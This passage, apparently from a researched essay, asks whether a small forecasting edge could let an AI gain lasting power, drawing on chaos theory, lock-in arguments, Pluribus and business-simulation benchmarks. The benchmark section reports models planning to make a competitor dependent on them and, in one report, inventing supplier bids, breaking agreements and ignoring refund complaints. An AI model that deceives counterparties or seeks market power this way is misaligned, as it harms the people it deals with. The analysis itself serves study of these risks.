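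Even if it is, the protection would be limited. It may be easy to predict how someone will vote, even though nobody can predict their exact thoughts on a given day. A campaign can also gain from knowing that a message will persuade 2% of the people who hear it, without knowing which 2%.

### Why an AI engineer might gain more than an AI chief executive

In 2022 Barak and Edelman extended the argument from weather to companies and countries. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking, but doubt that it will gain much from better long-term strategies.

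Like Neil Lawrence, they argue that extra intelligence stops improving predictions beyond some horizon, where even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule. They expect this in business and politics because so many unpredictable people interact. Their evidence comes mainly from weather and economic forecasting, though they also mention that Swedish chief executives had lower cognitive scores than Swedish doctors.

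The horizon formula implies that an edge would matter most near the end of the forecast horizon and not at all beyond it. Suppose errors double every day, and the initial error is 1/128 of the tolerable size for a rival and half that for the AI. After one day, both forecasts are excellent. After seven days, the rival's forecast is useless, while the AI's error is still only half the tolerable size. The AI's forecast becomes useless a day later.

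Barak and Edelman then separate jobs by how soon someone can judge the results. Engineers can test a bridge design before construction, but nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. They therefore expect AI engineers to be more useful than AI chief executives.

They also expect engineers to be easier to train. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for good results. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. If the reward comes only at the end, a system that must complete 1,000 steps almost never receives one to learn from.

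AI tools that help people compete, as in the contest between two firms, could be limited to short-term goals, such as writing a program or finding a security flaw. Barak and Edelman think people could get most of AI's benefits from such systems. People might even extract useful parts from an AI with long-term goals and use those parts without the goals.

They illustrate the difference with two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and a manager could check whether market share rose. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy that makes sense only as a whole, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen for reasons that depend on an enormous number of possible continuations. The board would have to trust it for years without understanding the plan. They doubt that a board would do so, or that such a complex plan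 would work in an unpredictable world.

Some of what they wrote about AI is now out of date. In 2022 reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, and AI systems could not replace software engineers. Developers have since used reinforcement learning widely to train language models, and by late 2026 AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Training over many steps was therefore less of an obstacle than it seemed. But a day of programming is still short-term work in their sense, because someone can run the program and see whether it works, so success at it is little evidence of how well AI would do at ten-year strategies.

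Even if their argument is right, it may not refute the small-edge claim, because they conclude only that a long-term AI would probably lack a *significant* advantage over people with short-term AI. If long-term AI were only slightly more useful than short-term AI, perhaps by as much as 50% more computing power would help, competition might still push most companies to adopt it. Their argument is a stronger objection where forecasts have reached the baseline, because the edge there is zero and cannot accumulate.

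### Does the argument also rule out human planning?

One reply to these limits is that if chaos made long-term planning useless, it would be useless for people too, yet people have built cathedrals over several generations and landed on the Moon.

Heninger anticipates this reply. He notes that good pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. Cathedral builders likewise didn't need to predict each day's weather, only to design buildings that could withstand whatever weather came. A commenter on *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, the version of his essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that his calculation concerns a table without a player and therefore doesn't establish any limit on how well someone can play.

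The reply refutes the claim that chaos makes planning impossible, but it doesn't show that an AI could plan much better than people. People may already have found most of what is predictable in the world, although weather forecasting suggests that there was still more to find in recent years. ECMWF reported that its forecasts of the Madden–Julian oscillation, a major pattern of tropical weather, were skillful up to about 27 days ahead in 2013, a gain of about one day per year since 2004. Nobody knows how much predictions about politics or technology could still improve.

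### Wealth and technology can keep growing

The horizon formula assumes that a system stays within bounds. Temperatures rise and fall within a range, so the effect of an unusually warm week eventually fades. But wealth and technology have grown for centuries and may be far from any physical limit. In a growing system, a lead can last, as with the fund that earns 8% a year while its rival earns 7%.

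This kind of growth can also be easier to forecast than the weather. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year on average, with random variation of about 2 percentage points from year to year. After 50 years it will be about 2.7 times as large, and the random variation will leave an uncertainty of only about 14%. A mistake about the average growth rate would matter more. If the true rate is 3%, the economy will be over 60% larger than forecast.

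The reply is right that chaos in the details doesn't prevent long-term growth. But rivals can use the same simple rule to forecast the same trend, so the forecast gives nobody an edge. An AI would have to predict something less obvious, such as which industry will grow fastest, or own more of what is growing. The reply therefore better supports the idea that an early lead can persist than the idea that an AI could forecast well enough to gain one.

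### Small pushes can control some chaotic systems

Sensitivity to small changes makes a system hard to predict, but it also lets a small push have a large effect. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to use such pushes to stabilize a chaotic system.

Their method works on an equation that repeatedly squares a number and subtracts 1.9. If the number is about −0.966, the equation gives the same number back, so in principle it could stay there. In practice, any small deviation nearly doubles at each step and the number moves away. A controller waits until the number comes close to −0.966, then changes the 1.9 very slightly so that the next value lands almost exactly on −0.966. If the controller can change the 1.9 by at most 0.01, it has to wait until the number is within about 0.005 of −0.966, which typically takes hundreds of steps. After that, the corrections only need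 to be a few times as large as the measurement error.

The controller doesn't need a long-range forecast, but it must know how the system responds to a push and must act quickly. If it receives each value ten steps late, a deviation will have grown about 700-fold before the controller can respond. The method also works only for states that the system could already stay in without a push, which limits the outcomes the controller can choose.

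A single push without later corrections can steer events only as far ahead as they can be forecast. Unmeasured errors grow as fast as the effects of the push, so beyond the forecast horizon the push will change what happens, but nobody can predict how.

Keeping a pendulum upright by moving its base likewise requires fast measurements and a good model of how the pendulum moves. Rapidly vibrating the base can hold a pendulum upright without any measurements, but the vibration has to be strong and can never stop. It is unclear whether anyone could control a society in either way. Economic statistics arrive weeks or months late, and a change in interest rates can take more than a year to have its full effect. Nobody has a reliable equation for how voters respond to a policy, and their response may change once they notice that someone is trying to steer them.

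An AI trying to steer a country would also face rivals pushing the other way, which a pendulum doesn't have. Opponents who react faster could cancel the AI's small pushes with small pushes of their own, even if they were less intelligent. They could also make some decisions at random, which would stop any AI from predicting those decisions. Control of chaos is therefore weak evidence that an AI could steer a country, though it is a good answer to the claim that unpredictable systems can't be steered.

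### Replanning instead of long forecasts

An AI that keeps correcting course, like Sotala's game player, may need only short forecasts. Suppose it is trying to keep some quantity at zero, but at each step any deviation doubles and random events add about one unit of error. Without correction, the deviation will typically be about 600,000 units after 20 steps. If the AI measures and cancels the deviation at every step, it has to predict only one step ahead each time, and the deviation stays at about one unit.

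This works only if the AI has enough power to make the corrections. Suppose a deviation doubles at each step and the AI can then remove at most 10 units. A deviation of 8 grows to 16, and the correction reduces it to 6. A deviation of 12 grows to 24, and the correction leaves 14. The next two steps leave 18 and then 26, and the AI can never bring the deviation back down. Acting early can therefore matter more than acting forcefully, and a slightly better short-range forecast could give the AI enough warning to act while the deviation is still small enough to correct.

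Replanning is the best of these replies because people already do it. Companies revise their budgets, and generals change their plans after every battle. For the same reason, replanning doesn't automatically give an AI an edge, especially over people whose own AI tools help them replan. The AI would have to replan more accurately or more often than they do. It might do so by revising its plans every hour while a rival company waited for its quarterly board meeting.

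Some decisions offer few chances to replan. A manufacturer that has built a factory for the wrong battery can't get the money back, and a government can't undo a war. Replanning also requires evidence of whether the plan is working. If an action's effects take decades to appear, the AI may not learn that it chose wrongly until it is too late to change the plan. Money, allies and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so the AI can pursue them without knowing exactly how it will use them, but turning them into a particular outcome a century later is harder.

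## Models of whether influence lasts

An AI that has used its forecasts to get rich or win elections has influence, but other people will decide how long the effects last. Suppose its advice helps a party win a close election, and the party passes a law the AI wanted. The next government may repeal the law. Or the other party might have passed much the same law two years later anyway, in which case the AI changed very little.

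### A constant rate of cancellation

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney modeled whether influence lasts. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the far future, and Tarsney was testing it against the objection that nobody can predict those effects.

In his model, someone tries to put the world into a chosen state, and the attempt raises the probability of that state by *p*. His main example is the survival of civilization, but the state could also be a law or an institution. After that, events that make the attempt irrelevant arrive at a constant average rate, *r*. A revolution might abolish the law, or a treaty might force every country to adopt it. In both cases it no longer matters who won the original election. The chance that no such event has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*),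 so

remaining influence after *t* years = *p* × e^(−*rt*)

Influence falls by half every ln 2/*r* years, or about 0.69/*r*.

| Cancellation rate per year | Half-life | Left after 100 years | Left after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | 0.005% | almost nothing |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99% | 90% |

Tarsney's model starts 1,000 years from now because he uses it only for the far future. The arithmetic is the same for an AI that gains influence today, but a constant rate is a cruder assumption over the next few decades, when people can foresee some of the threats.

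If the law matters equally in every year, its total expected effect is *p*/*r* years. An AI that raises the chance of passing it from 50% to 52% therefore adds two expected years of the law if the yearly chance of cancellation is 1%, but only about ten weeks if it is 10%. Drafting the law so that it is half as likely to be cancelled each year would double the effect, as would doubling *p*. A forecaster who is slightly better at judging which laws will last could therefore gain as much influence as one who is slightly better at getting them passed.

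Nobody knows the cancellation rate for most things, and this uncertainty makes long-lasting influence more likely than the average rate would suggest. If the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% a year, the expected share of the influence left after a century is about 45%, because there is an even chance that the rate is 0.1%, which would leave about 90%. A rate of about 5%, the average of the two, would leave only 0.6%.

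Tarsney used the model to compare spending $1 million on public health with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. With cautious assumptions, and if people eventually settle other star systems, reducing extinction risk does more good when the cancellation rate is below about 0.0135% a year, which corresponds to a half-life of roughly 5,100 years. If people stay in the solar system, the half-life has to be at least about 58 million years. Less cautious assumptions about what the money achieves and how much a future civilization would be worth reduce the required half-life to a little over a century.

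These half-lives apply to survival. Tarsney suggests that changes to institutions or social values are easier to undo, and easier for someone else to make later. Most of what an AI could achieve with a forecasting edge is change of this kind, so its influence probably fades faster.

### How much perfect foresight would be worth

Tarsney thinks the obstacle to shaping long-term outcomes is mostly a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of power. He imagines someone with an ordinary person's abilities who knows the true odds of every result of every possible action. This person could write a book telling key people how to put civilization on a good path, and include new theorems and accurate predictions to convince them to follow the advice.

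If he is right, foresight could be enough to shape the far future without any starting wealth or office. But his imaginary author knows the odds of everything, including events centuries away, while an AI that is 5 points more accurate about next year's elections could do little more than write a slightly more persuasive book. The thought experiment sets an upper limit on what foresight could do, but it gives no reason to think that influence is proportional to foresight.

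Influence can also last without mattering much. Suppose public attitudes drift randomly by one unit a year in either direction, with nothing pulling them back. As Tarsney notes, a push of one unit then shifts their expected position by one unit at every later date. But after 10,000 years, random drift will typically have moved attitudes by about 100 units, which is 100 times the effect of the push.

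### Cluelessness

In Tarsney's model, an action's effects eventually stop. The philosopher James Lenman had raised nearly the opposite worry in 2000, arguing that actions have enormous and mostly unforeseeable effects on the distant future, and that people therefore can't decide what to do based on consequences.

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of helping an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A few seconds is enough to change which sperm fertilizes the egg, so a different child is born, lives a different life and has different descendants. The effects spread with each generation rather than shrinking.

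We also can't count on the good and bad effects canceling out. If an action has *n* independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of *n*, so 10,000 effects typically add up to about 100 times the size of one. Helping the old woman almost certainly changes the world by far more than the value of helping her, but nobody knows whether for better or worse.

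Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless. For any story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. The two possibilities should have equal probability, so they cancel in the expected value even though they won't cancel in reality.

The rule behind this reply assigns equal probabilities whenever the evidence favors neither side. Lenman rejects it because it can give contradictory probabilities. The probability that a book of unknown color is red could be one half, because the book is either red or not, or one in ten, because there are ten possible colors. Greaves answers that this refutes the rule only if it is meant to apply everywhere, and that people routinely rely on restricted versions, for example when they interpret medical trials.

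A small forecasting edge would be almost useless here. To know whether helping the woman leads to a dictator, an AI would have to predict centuries of chance meetings, much further ahead than chaos allows, so it would have no more reason than anyone else to prefer one side of the road.

Greaves is more worried about choices where there are real arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Donating bed nets, for example, saves children from malaria. It also affects population size, which might be good or bad over the long run, and outside funding for health care might weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. She explores the idea that a reasonable person should hold a range of probabilities about such questions, with some probabilities favoring donating and others not. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between the two kinds of case and concludes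 that the problem is worse than she believes.

If the distinction holds, an AI could help with the harder cases, because they offer evidence to weigh. Suppose option A is better than option B by 10 units in the near term, but one of the two will turn out better by 1,000 units in the distant future. Someone with no idea which one should choose A. Suppose, however, that an AI that picks the better distant future 51% of the time recommends B. B's expected advantage in the distant future is then 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20 units. This exceeds A's near-term advantage of 10, so with stakes this large, an edge of one percentage point over chance is enough to reverse the decision.

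It is hard to verify that the AI is right 51% of the time rather than 49%. Even for bets that pay out at once, it takes about 10,000 results to tell a 51% record from luck, and forecasts about the year 2500 can't be checked until then. Anyone relying on those forecasts would have to assume that the AI's accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. Choices of this size are also rare, so an AI with a real edge would still get nearly half of them wrong and have little chance to make up for it by repetition.

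*Clues for Consequentialists*, a reply to Lenman, argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that people can follow them without tracing each effect. An AI might be slightly better at finding such patterns. Its rivals could then copy the patterns it followed, but this would not be a loss if the AI only wanted the future to go well.

### Early accidents that decide the winner

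In some systems the first few events matter far more than later ones. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of railways, which benefit more from a track gauge when more connecting lines use it. Economists say such a technology has increasing returns, because each new user makes it more attractive to the next.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that when competing technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them, small random events can decide which one wins. The winner isn't necessarily the best technology, and ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to displace it. According to *W. Brian Arthur*, the Santa Fe Institute's summary of his work, a firm can also get ahead through good strategy and then use that lead to dominate the market.

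Massari's urn works in a similar way. It starts with one red and one white ball, and each draw adds another ball of the color drawn. If each ball stands for a user, every new user makes that color more likely to attract the next one. The expected final share of red balls always equals the current share.

Adding one red ball at the start therefore moves the expected final share of red from 1/2 to 2/3. After 1,000 draws, if the urn is evenly split, adding one red ball moves the expected share from 501/1,002 to 502/1,003, a change of about 0.0005. Raising it to 2/3 at that stage would take 501 extra red balls.

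| Draws so far (urn evenly split) | Change in expected final share from one red ball | Chance that red ends up with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.038 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 51% |

Foresight is valuable here because it helps someone recognize an early moment before it has passed. Suppose there are 100 new technologies, each with its own urn, and only one of them will ever matter. An AI that adds one ball to a random urn at the start changes the important urn's share by about 0.0017 on average. If it waits 1,000 draws, until everyone knows which urn matters, its ball changes the share by only 0.0005. The random early guess therefore has more than three times the effect of the informed late choice. An AI whose forecasts raised its chance of picking the right urn at the start from 1% to 2% would double the average effect of guessing.

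A competitor who notices this can cancel the effect by adding a white ball to the same urn, which returns the expected share to 1/2. The accidents that make early moves powerful also make the result hard to foresee. In a passage quoted by the blog Snarkmarket, Arthur warns that when events too small for an observer's model to capture steer a technology's development, it may become impossible to predict market shares with any confidence.

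In an urn model, a late addition can always shift the outcome slightly, but in some markets it eventually has no effect. Suppose two incompatible systems compete, half of buyers slightly prefer one and half the other, and buyers arrive in random order. Once either system is ten users ahead, every later buyer chooses it. If the systems start level, reaching that lead takes 100 buyers on average. Until then, giving one system an extra user raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, whenever the user is added. Afterwards an extra user changes nothing, so the AI has to know whether either system has already reached that lead.

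If better forecasts give the AI's system a 51% chance of attracting each new buyer instead of 50%, its chance of winning the whole market rises to 60%. The chance is 77% if a system has to be 30 users ahead to win, and 98% if it has to be 100 ahead. A small edge helps most in a long contest, because luck has more time to average out. When a market settles after a few dozen buyers, the result still depends mostly on luck.

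### How advanced AI might make lock-in possible

Most people and groups that gain an advantage eventually lose it to a new invention or a new generation. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, could change this. In the paper, a feature of the world is locked in if nobody could tell before some moment how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a serious chance after that moment.

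The philosopher William MacAskill summarizes their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, gives that AGI control over the police and the army, and stores copies in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. If later versions start to drift from that goal, officials can load an original copy and ask it what the constitution requires, whereas courts today can't consult long-dead drafters such as James Madison.

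Finnveden and colleagues discuss several causes of past instability, including foreign intervention, aging and death, and technological or social changes that favor new values. MacAskill thinks each of these could weaken. Rulers might live indefinitely, perhaps as digital copies of themselves, or design successors who share their values. A world government would have no foreign enemies. If science discovered nearly everything there is to discover, no new invention would upset the existing order. He adds that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them.

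One objection to the idea that influence could last is that history has been in constant flux, and nearly every attempt to control the future has failed. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows that flux can end, but not that history has stable states to settle into.

MacAskill's better argument is that a group doesn't need permanent control at the start. If it can hold power for 10 years, it can use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. In Tarsney's terms, the cancellation rate keeps falling, and whether control lasts depends on how fast it falls. Suppose the group has an 80% chance of keeping power through each period, and each period is twice as long as the last. After ten periods, or about 10,000 years, its chance of still being in power is 11%, and this keeps falling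 toward zero. But if the risk of losing power halves with every period, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, the chance of holding power forever is about 65%.

MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how valuable the future will be. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He bases the estimate partly on a high chance of AGI within decades, followed by very rapid technological progress. The estimate is a judgment that no data set could test yet.

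### Objections to the lock-in arguments

The constitution example assumes that someone can give an AGI exactly the intended goal. If the AGI has misunderstood the constitution, the stored copies will preserve the misunderstanding, possibly for a very long time. An original copy may also give poor answers about situations its makers never imagined, as Madison might if asked about social media.

Tarsney gives a reason to doubt that the cancellation rate will fall. Most of the catastrophes that worry people today were unimaginable a century ago and came from new capabilities. New capabilities may likewise threaten a regime that has removed every known threat to its power. MacAskill answers that discoveries will eventually run out, but the regime has to survive all the discoveries before then. He thinks AI could compress them into years or decades, which would make the dangerous period shorter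 but much more dangerous.

Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, agree that values could lock in but doubt that concern for the distant future would be one of those values, because people favor themselves and those close to them. They also argue that it is easier to harm than to benefit, so accidental effects are more likely to be bad. This matters for the fifth link in the claim because an AI that gained lasting power could do lasting damage by accident far more easily than it could bring about the future it intended.

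Lock-in also helps whoever achieves it first, who may not be the better forecaster. MacAskill's example begins with a group that already governs the world, which is far more power than a 51% success rate provides. He argues that if AI capabilities grow explosively, a country with a small lead could soon have a decisive one. But that lead is in building AI, and a rival with worse forecasts and more computer chips might have it.

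Lock-in mainly raises the value of a small shift in the odds. Raising the chance of a preferred outcome by 2 percentage points adds two expected years of that outcome at a cancellation rate of 1%, but 2,000 years at 0.001%. The AI would still fail nearly as often as its rivals, and if a rival locked in its own preferences first, the AI would have no later rounds in which to catch up through slightly better forecasting.

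## Tests in games and simulated worlds

In a game or computer simulation, researchers can replay the same position thousands of times to average out luck, or change one action and keep the rest of the position the same to separate causes from correlations. They can't do this with real events. If a party follows an AI's advice and wins a close election, for example, nobody can rerun the campaign without the AI to see whether the party would have won anyway.

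Detecting a small effect takes many replays. Suppose an action raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. It would take about 800 games with the action and 800 without it for the expected difference to be two standard errors above zero. A computer might play those 1,600 games in an afternoon, while a country that votes every four years would need 6,400 years to hold as many elections.

### A small edge at the poker table

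Poker is a good test of a small edge under heavy chance because the better player still loses many hands. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em that learned by playing against copies of itself. After each practice hand, it calculated how much better or worse every alternative to its decisions would have done. It could do this because it had access to the rules and every player's strategy. The main part of this training used about $144 worth of computing at the prices of the time.

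Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in winnings, then played 10,000 hands against Pluribus over 12 days, five at a time. The big blind, a compulsory bet, was $100, and each player started with $10,000. Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds, or about $4.80, per hand, with a standard error of about $2.50. A program with no edge would have done that well about 3% of the time.

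Even this result relied on a statistical correction, which estimates how much of each hand's result came from luck and subtracts it. After the correction, the standard deviation was still about $250 a hand, or 52 times the edge. That is almost the same ratio as for the bettor who wins 51% of even-odds bets, and the edge would take about 10,900 hands to reach two standard errors. If uncorrected results varied four times as much, which would be ordinary for this kind of poker, the experiment would have needed about 170,000 hands, or roughly seven months at the same pace. The correction helps only researchers measuring the edge, because a player trying to live off it is paid the uncorrected amount.

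In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. They lost an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.015. One of them, Chris Ferguson, lost 0.025 with a standard error of 0.020, so his 5,000 hands alone were too few to establish that he was the weaker player.

Pluribus is good evidence for the first step in the claim, since a cheap program had a real edge over some of the best players in the world. It is much weaker evidence that such an edge accumulates, because every player began every hand with $10,000, so Pluribus could never use its winnings to make bigger bets.

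### Conditional and causal forecasts

Pluribus had the rules of poker, so it could calculate what each action would lead to. An AI trying to influence a country would have to predict the effects of its actions without such rules.

An ordinary forecast might give the chance that the opposition wins the next election, while a conditional forecast might give the chance of a recession if it wins. An opposition win and a recession can occur together without one causing the other, as with the campaign advertisement in the earlier example. Astral Codex Ten points out that a bad economy may help the opposition win and then stay bad the next year, whoever is in office.

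Suppose the economy is bad before half of all elections. The opposition wins 80% of the time when the economy is bad and 20% when it is good, and either state has an 80% chance of lasting another year. The election result doesn't affect the economy, yet the chance of a bad economy next year is 68% if the opposition wins and 32% if it loses. A forecaster who gives those two probabilities is exactly right and would build up an excellent record on conditional questions. But an AI that spent a fortune on defeating the opposition to protect the economy would have no effect on the economy.

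AI systems have had trouble even with conditional questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found in tests in about 2025 that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. In 2026 the Institute's experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, although it had caught up with them on ordinary ones. They expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump.

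Holding the other causes fixed can turn conditional forecasts into a causal one. In the example, an AI that looked only at years with a bad economy before the election would find an 80% chance of a bad economy afterwards, whoever won. Ten such yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask a person about, but an AI can easily go through them all. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method fails if an important cause is missing from the list.

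### Forecasting a strategy game

The Institute scores causal forecasts using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization in which nations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) froze 11 games at turn 60, gave language models a detailed report on each, and asked them about the state of the game between turns 90 and 270. One question was whether a civilization called Komi would have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

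The average Brier scores of nine models ranged from 0.220 to 0.313. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, which is better than some of the models did. The average across models was 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead and 0.287 for questions 150 turns ahead, so the typical model had passed its forecast horizon by 150 turns. The models answered questions about the current turn almost perfectly, so they could interpret the reports. All nine date from 2025, and newer models may forecast further ahead. The only test of people was a pilot with ten participants, too few to show how people compare with the models. Their combined forecasts did no better than spreading the probability evenly.

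For the causal questions, the researchers copied a saved game, changed one thing and let the game continue. They either switched a civilization's government to a republic or gave the civilization 500 extra gold. When told about the change, all nine models forecast the altered game slightly more accurately on average. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.165 when the stated condition changed nothing and 0.360 when it was the switch to a republic. The model clearly reacted to the change, but 0.360 is a very poor score.

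Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations, and they scored each question against a single continuation of the game. An extra 500 gold could change which wars break out, so one continuation mixes the effect of the gold with later luck. They suggest replaying each starting position many times, which would come much closer to measuring the gold's effect.

The same group found that greater capability can make some forecasts worse. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked 28 models to forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury, giving a range of likely values instead of the probability of an event. More capable models did better 30 turns ahead (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but worse 210 turns ahead (−0.42). They were quicker to recognize fast growth and assume it would continue, so their high estimates were much too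 high when something ended the growth. The more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same game.

Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in real data on Covid cases, house prices and hyperinflation. Telling the models what the data measured fixed the problem for Covid but not for hyperinflation. In one forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stop the inflation but still extrapolated the trend, and its median estimates were about seven million times too high. An investor with this flaw could predict the direction of a price correctly and still go bankrupt by betting too much.

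### Running a simulated business

Unlike a forecaster in these tests, an AI running a simulated business has to act on its forecasts, and a mistake today leaves it with less money tomorrow.

*Vending-Bench* (2025), an early test of this kind from the startup Andon Labs, had language models run a single vending machine. Even the best models failed badly in some runs. The failures typically began with a small mistake, such as believing that an order had arrived when it had not. The model then pursued something irrelevant or gave up on the business. The Decoder quotes the researchers as saying that models rarely recovered.

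Three later tests are longer or more complicated. Vending-Bench 2 adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run up to four online stores each, using product data from a real Chinese marketplace. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a network of 20 vending machines and compared them with a simple program that follows standard inventory formulas. The comparison figure for Vending-Bench 2 is Andon Labs' estimate for a strong human strategy, as reported on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. The top score, reported by TechFeed, is from July 2026.

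| Test | Starting money and length | Runs per model | Best average result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500, one year | 5 | $11,182 (Claude Opus 5) | about $63,000, strong human strategy |
| E-Commerce Bench | 100,000 yuan, one year | 5 | 1,431,425 yuan (GPT-5.6 Sol) | about 1,100 yuan, weakest model |
| AutoVend | 40,000 yuan, 180 days | 3 | 309,350 yuan (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 210,970 yuan, simple program |

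GPT-6.1 Sol beat the simple program in all three of its AutoVend runs and ended with 47% more money on average, which is what an extra 0.2% of growth per day would produce over 180 days. The other four models all finished below the program. GPT-6.1 Sol's result looks like a small edge compounding into a large one, but that compounding could not have continued for long. The model had 20 machines that held at most 200 items each and could not buy more, so extra cash soon had little use. Daily growth was lower late in the test than early on in 13 of the 15 runs.

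The same model's results could vary widely between runs. In E-Commerce Bench, Qwen3.7-Max finished one year-long run with 6,290 yuan and another with 358,790. The simulator gives the same results for the same actions, and only the wording of suppliers' messages varies, so the gap came from the model's different choices, whose effects compounded, and not from market luck. An AI that does well on average could still ruin an owner who gets only one run.

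Early mistakes did the most damage because the stores had to spend money weeks before they received any. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17 in two of its five runs, before it had received any income. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus filled four stores with stock in January, sold too little of it and went bankrupt in May. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Caution also limited earnings, as the two models that earned the most kept the smallest cash reserves of the 14 that never went bankrupt.

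The models were also poor at learning from mistakes. This matters because the best answer to the limits on prediction was that an AI could keep correcting course. Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and product that the model dealt with more than once in the same run. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers accounted for a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. Shi and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which GLM-5.3-Flash tried on day 163 to send out four batches of a product when only three units were left. It corrected the order but not the plan behind it, and on day 168 it tried to send the same four batches again.

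Models with better judgment on one kind of decision did not reliably earn more. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but ranked in the middle on earnings. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, though it ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version of its test, in which models sell in the same place and can trade with each other. In a July 2026 round that TechFeed describes, GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400. Claude Opus 5, which had averaged over $11,000 without competitors, finished with about $7,000. One round can't establish which model is better.

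Some models try to use their profits to gain market power. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This is a small example of the fourth link of the claim, though planning this in a simulation is far from achieving a monopoly.

### What simulated worlds leave out

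Simulated worlds contain only the causes their designers put in. In AutoVend, Shi and colleagues based demand for each product on six months of real sales, but they assumed how strongly customers respond to prices. A model that learns to set good prices there has learned that assumption, which may be wrong about real customers.

The rules of a game like Freeciv also stay fixed, whereas a party that wins a real election may change the voting system. Cheating can also have fewer consequences than in real life. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A real company that did this for years would probably face lawsuits.

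Opponents in these tests have little time to adapt, if they can adapt at all. The other civilizations in Freeciv follow fixed rules. The poker professionals could study Pluribus, which never changed its strategy, but they had only 12 days. Brown and Sandholm point out that AIs had also beaten top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but that people learned to beat those AIs with experience. A government or a rival company would have years to learn how to counter a superintelligent AI.

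Finally, the questions are chosen in advance. Every model receives the same list of Freeciv questions, which cover things like cities, technologies and treasuries. Outside a game, the hard part may be noticing that a question needs asking. In 2019, a restaurant owner could have had excellent forecasts of rents, wages and competition for the next year but no forecast of a pandemic.

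## Forecasting contests between AI systems and people

Forecasting contests are the most direct test of the claim's first step, that an AI's probabilities can be more accurate than its rivals'. They use real events, so no designer can leave out an important cause by mistake. In mid-2025 the best human forecasters were still clearly ahead of the best AI systems. By the summer of 2026 the two were about level, and people now argue about how fair the contests were and how much more AI could improve.

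### How FutureEval works

Metaculus, a website where people forecast real events, runs a series of contests called FutureEval. It includes a leaderboard of standard AI models that all get the same instructions, tournaments for forecasting bots that developers build, and human forecasts for comparison (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026).

The best comparison is between a team of ten bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their past accuracy and clear explanations. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered a random third of these. Bots had 90 minutes for each question and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals had three days and could discuss the question with each other.

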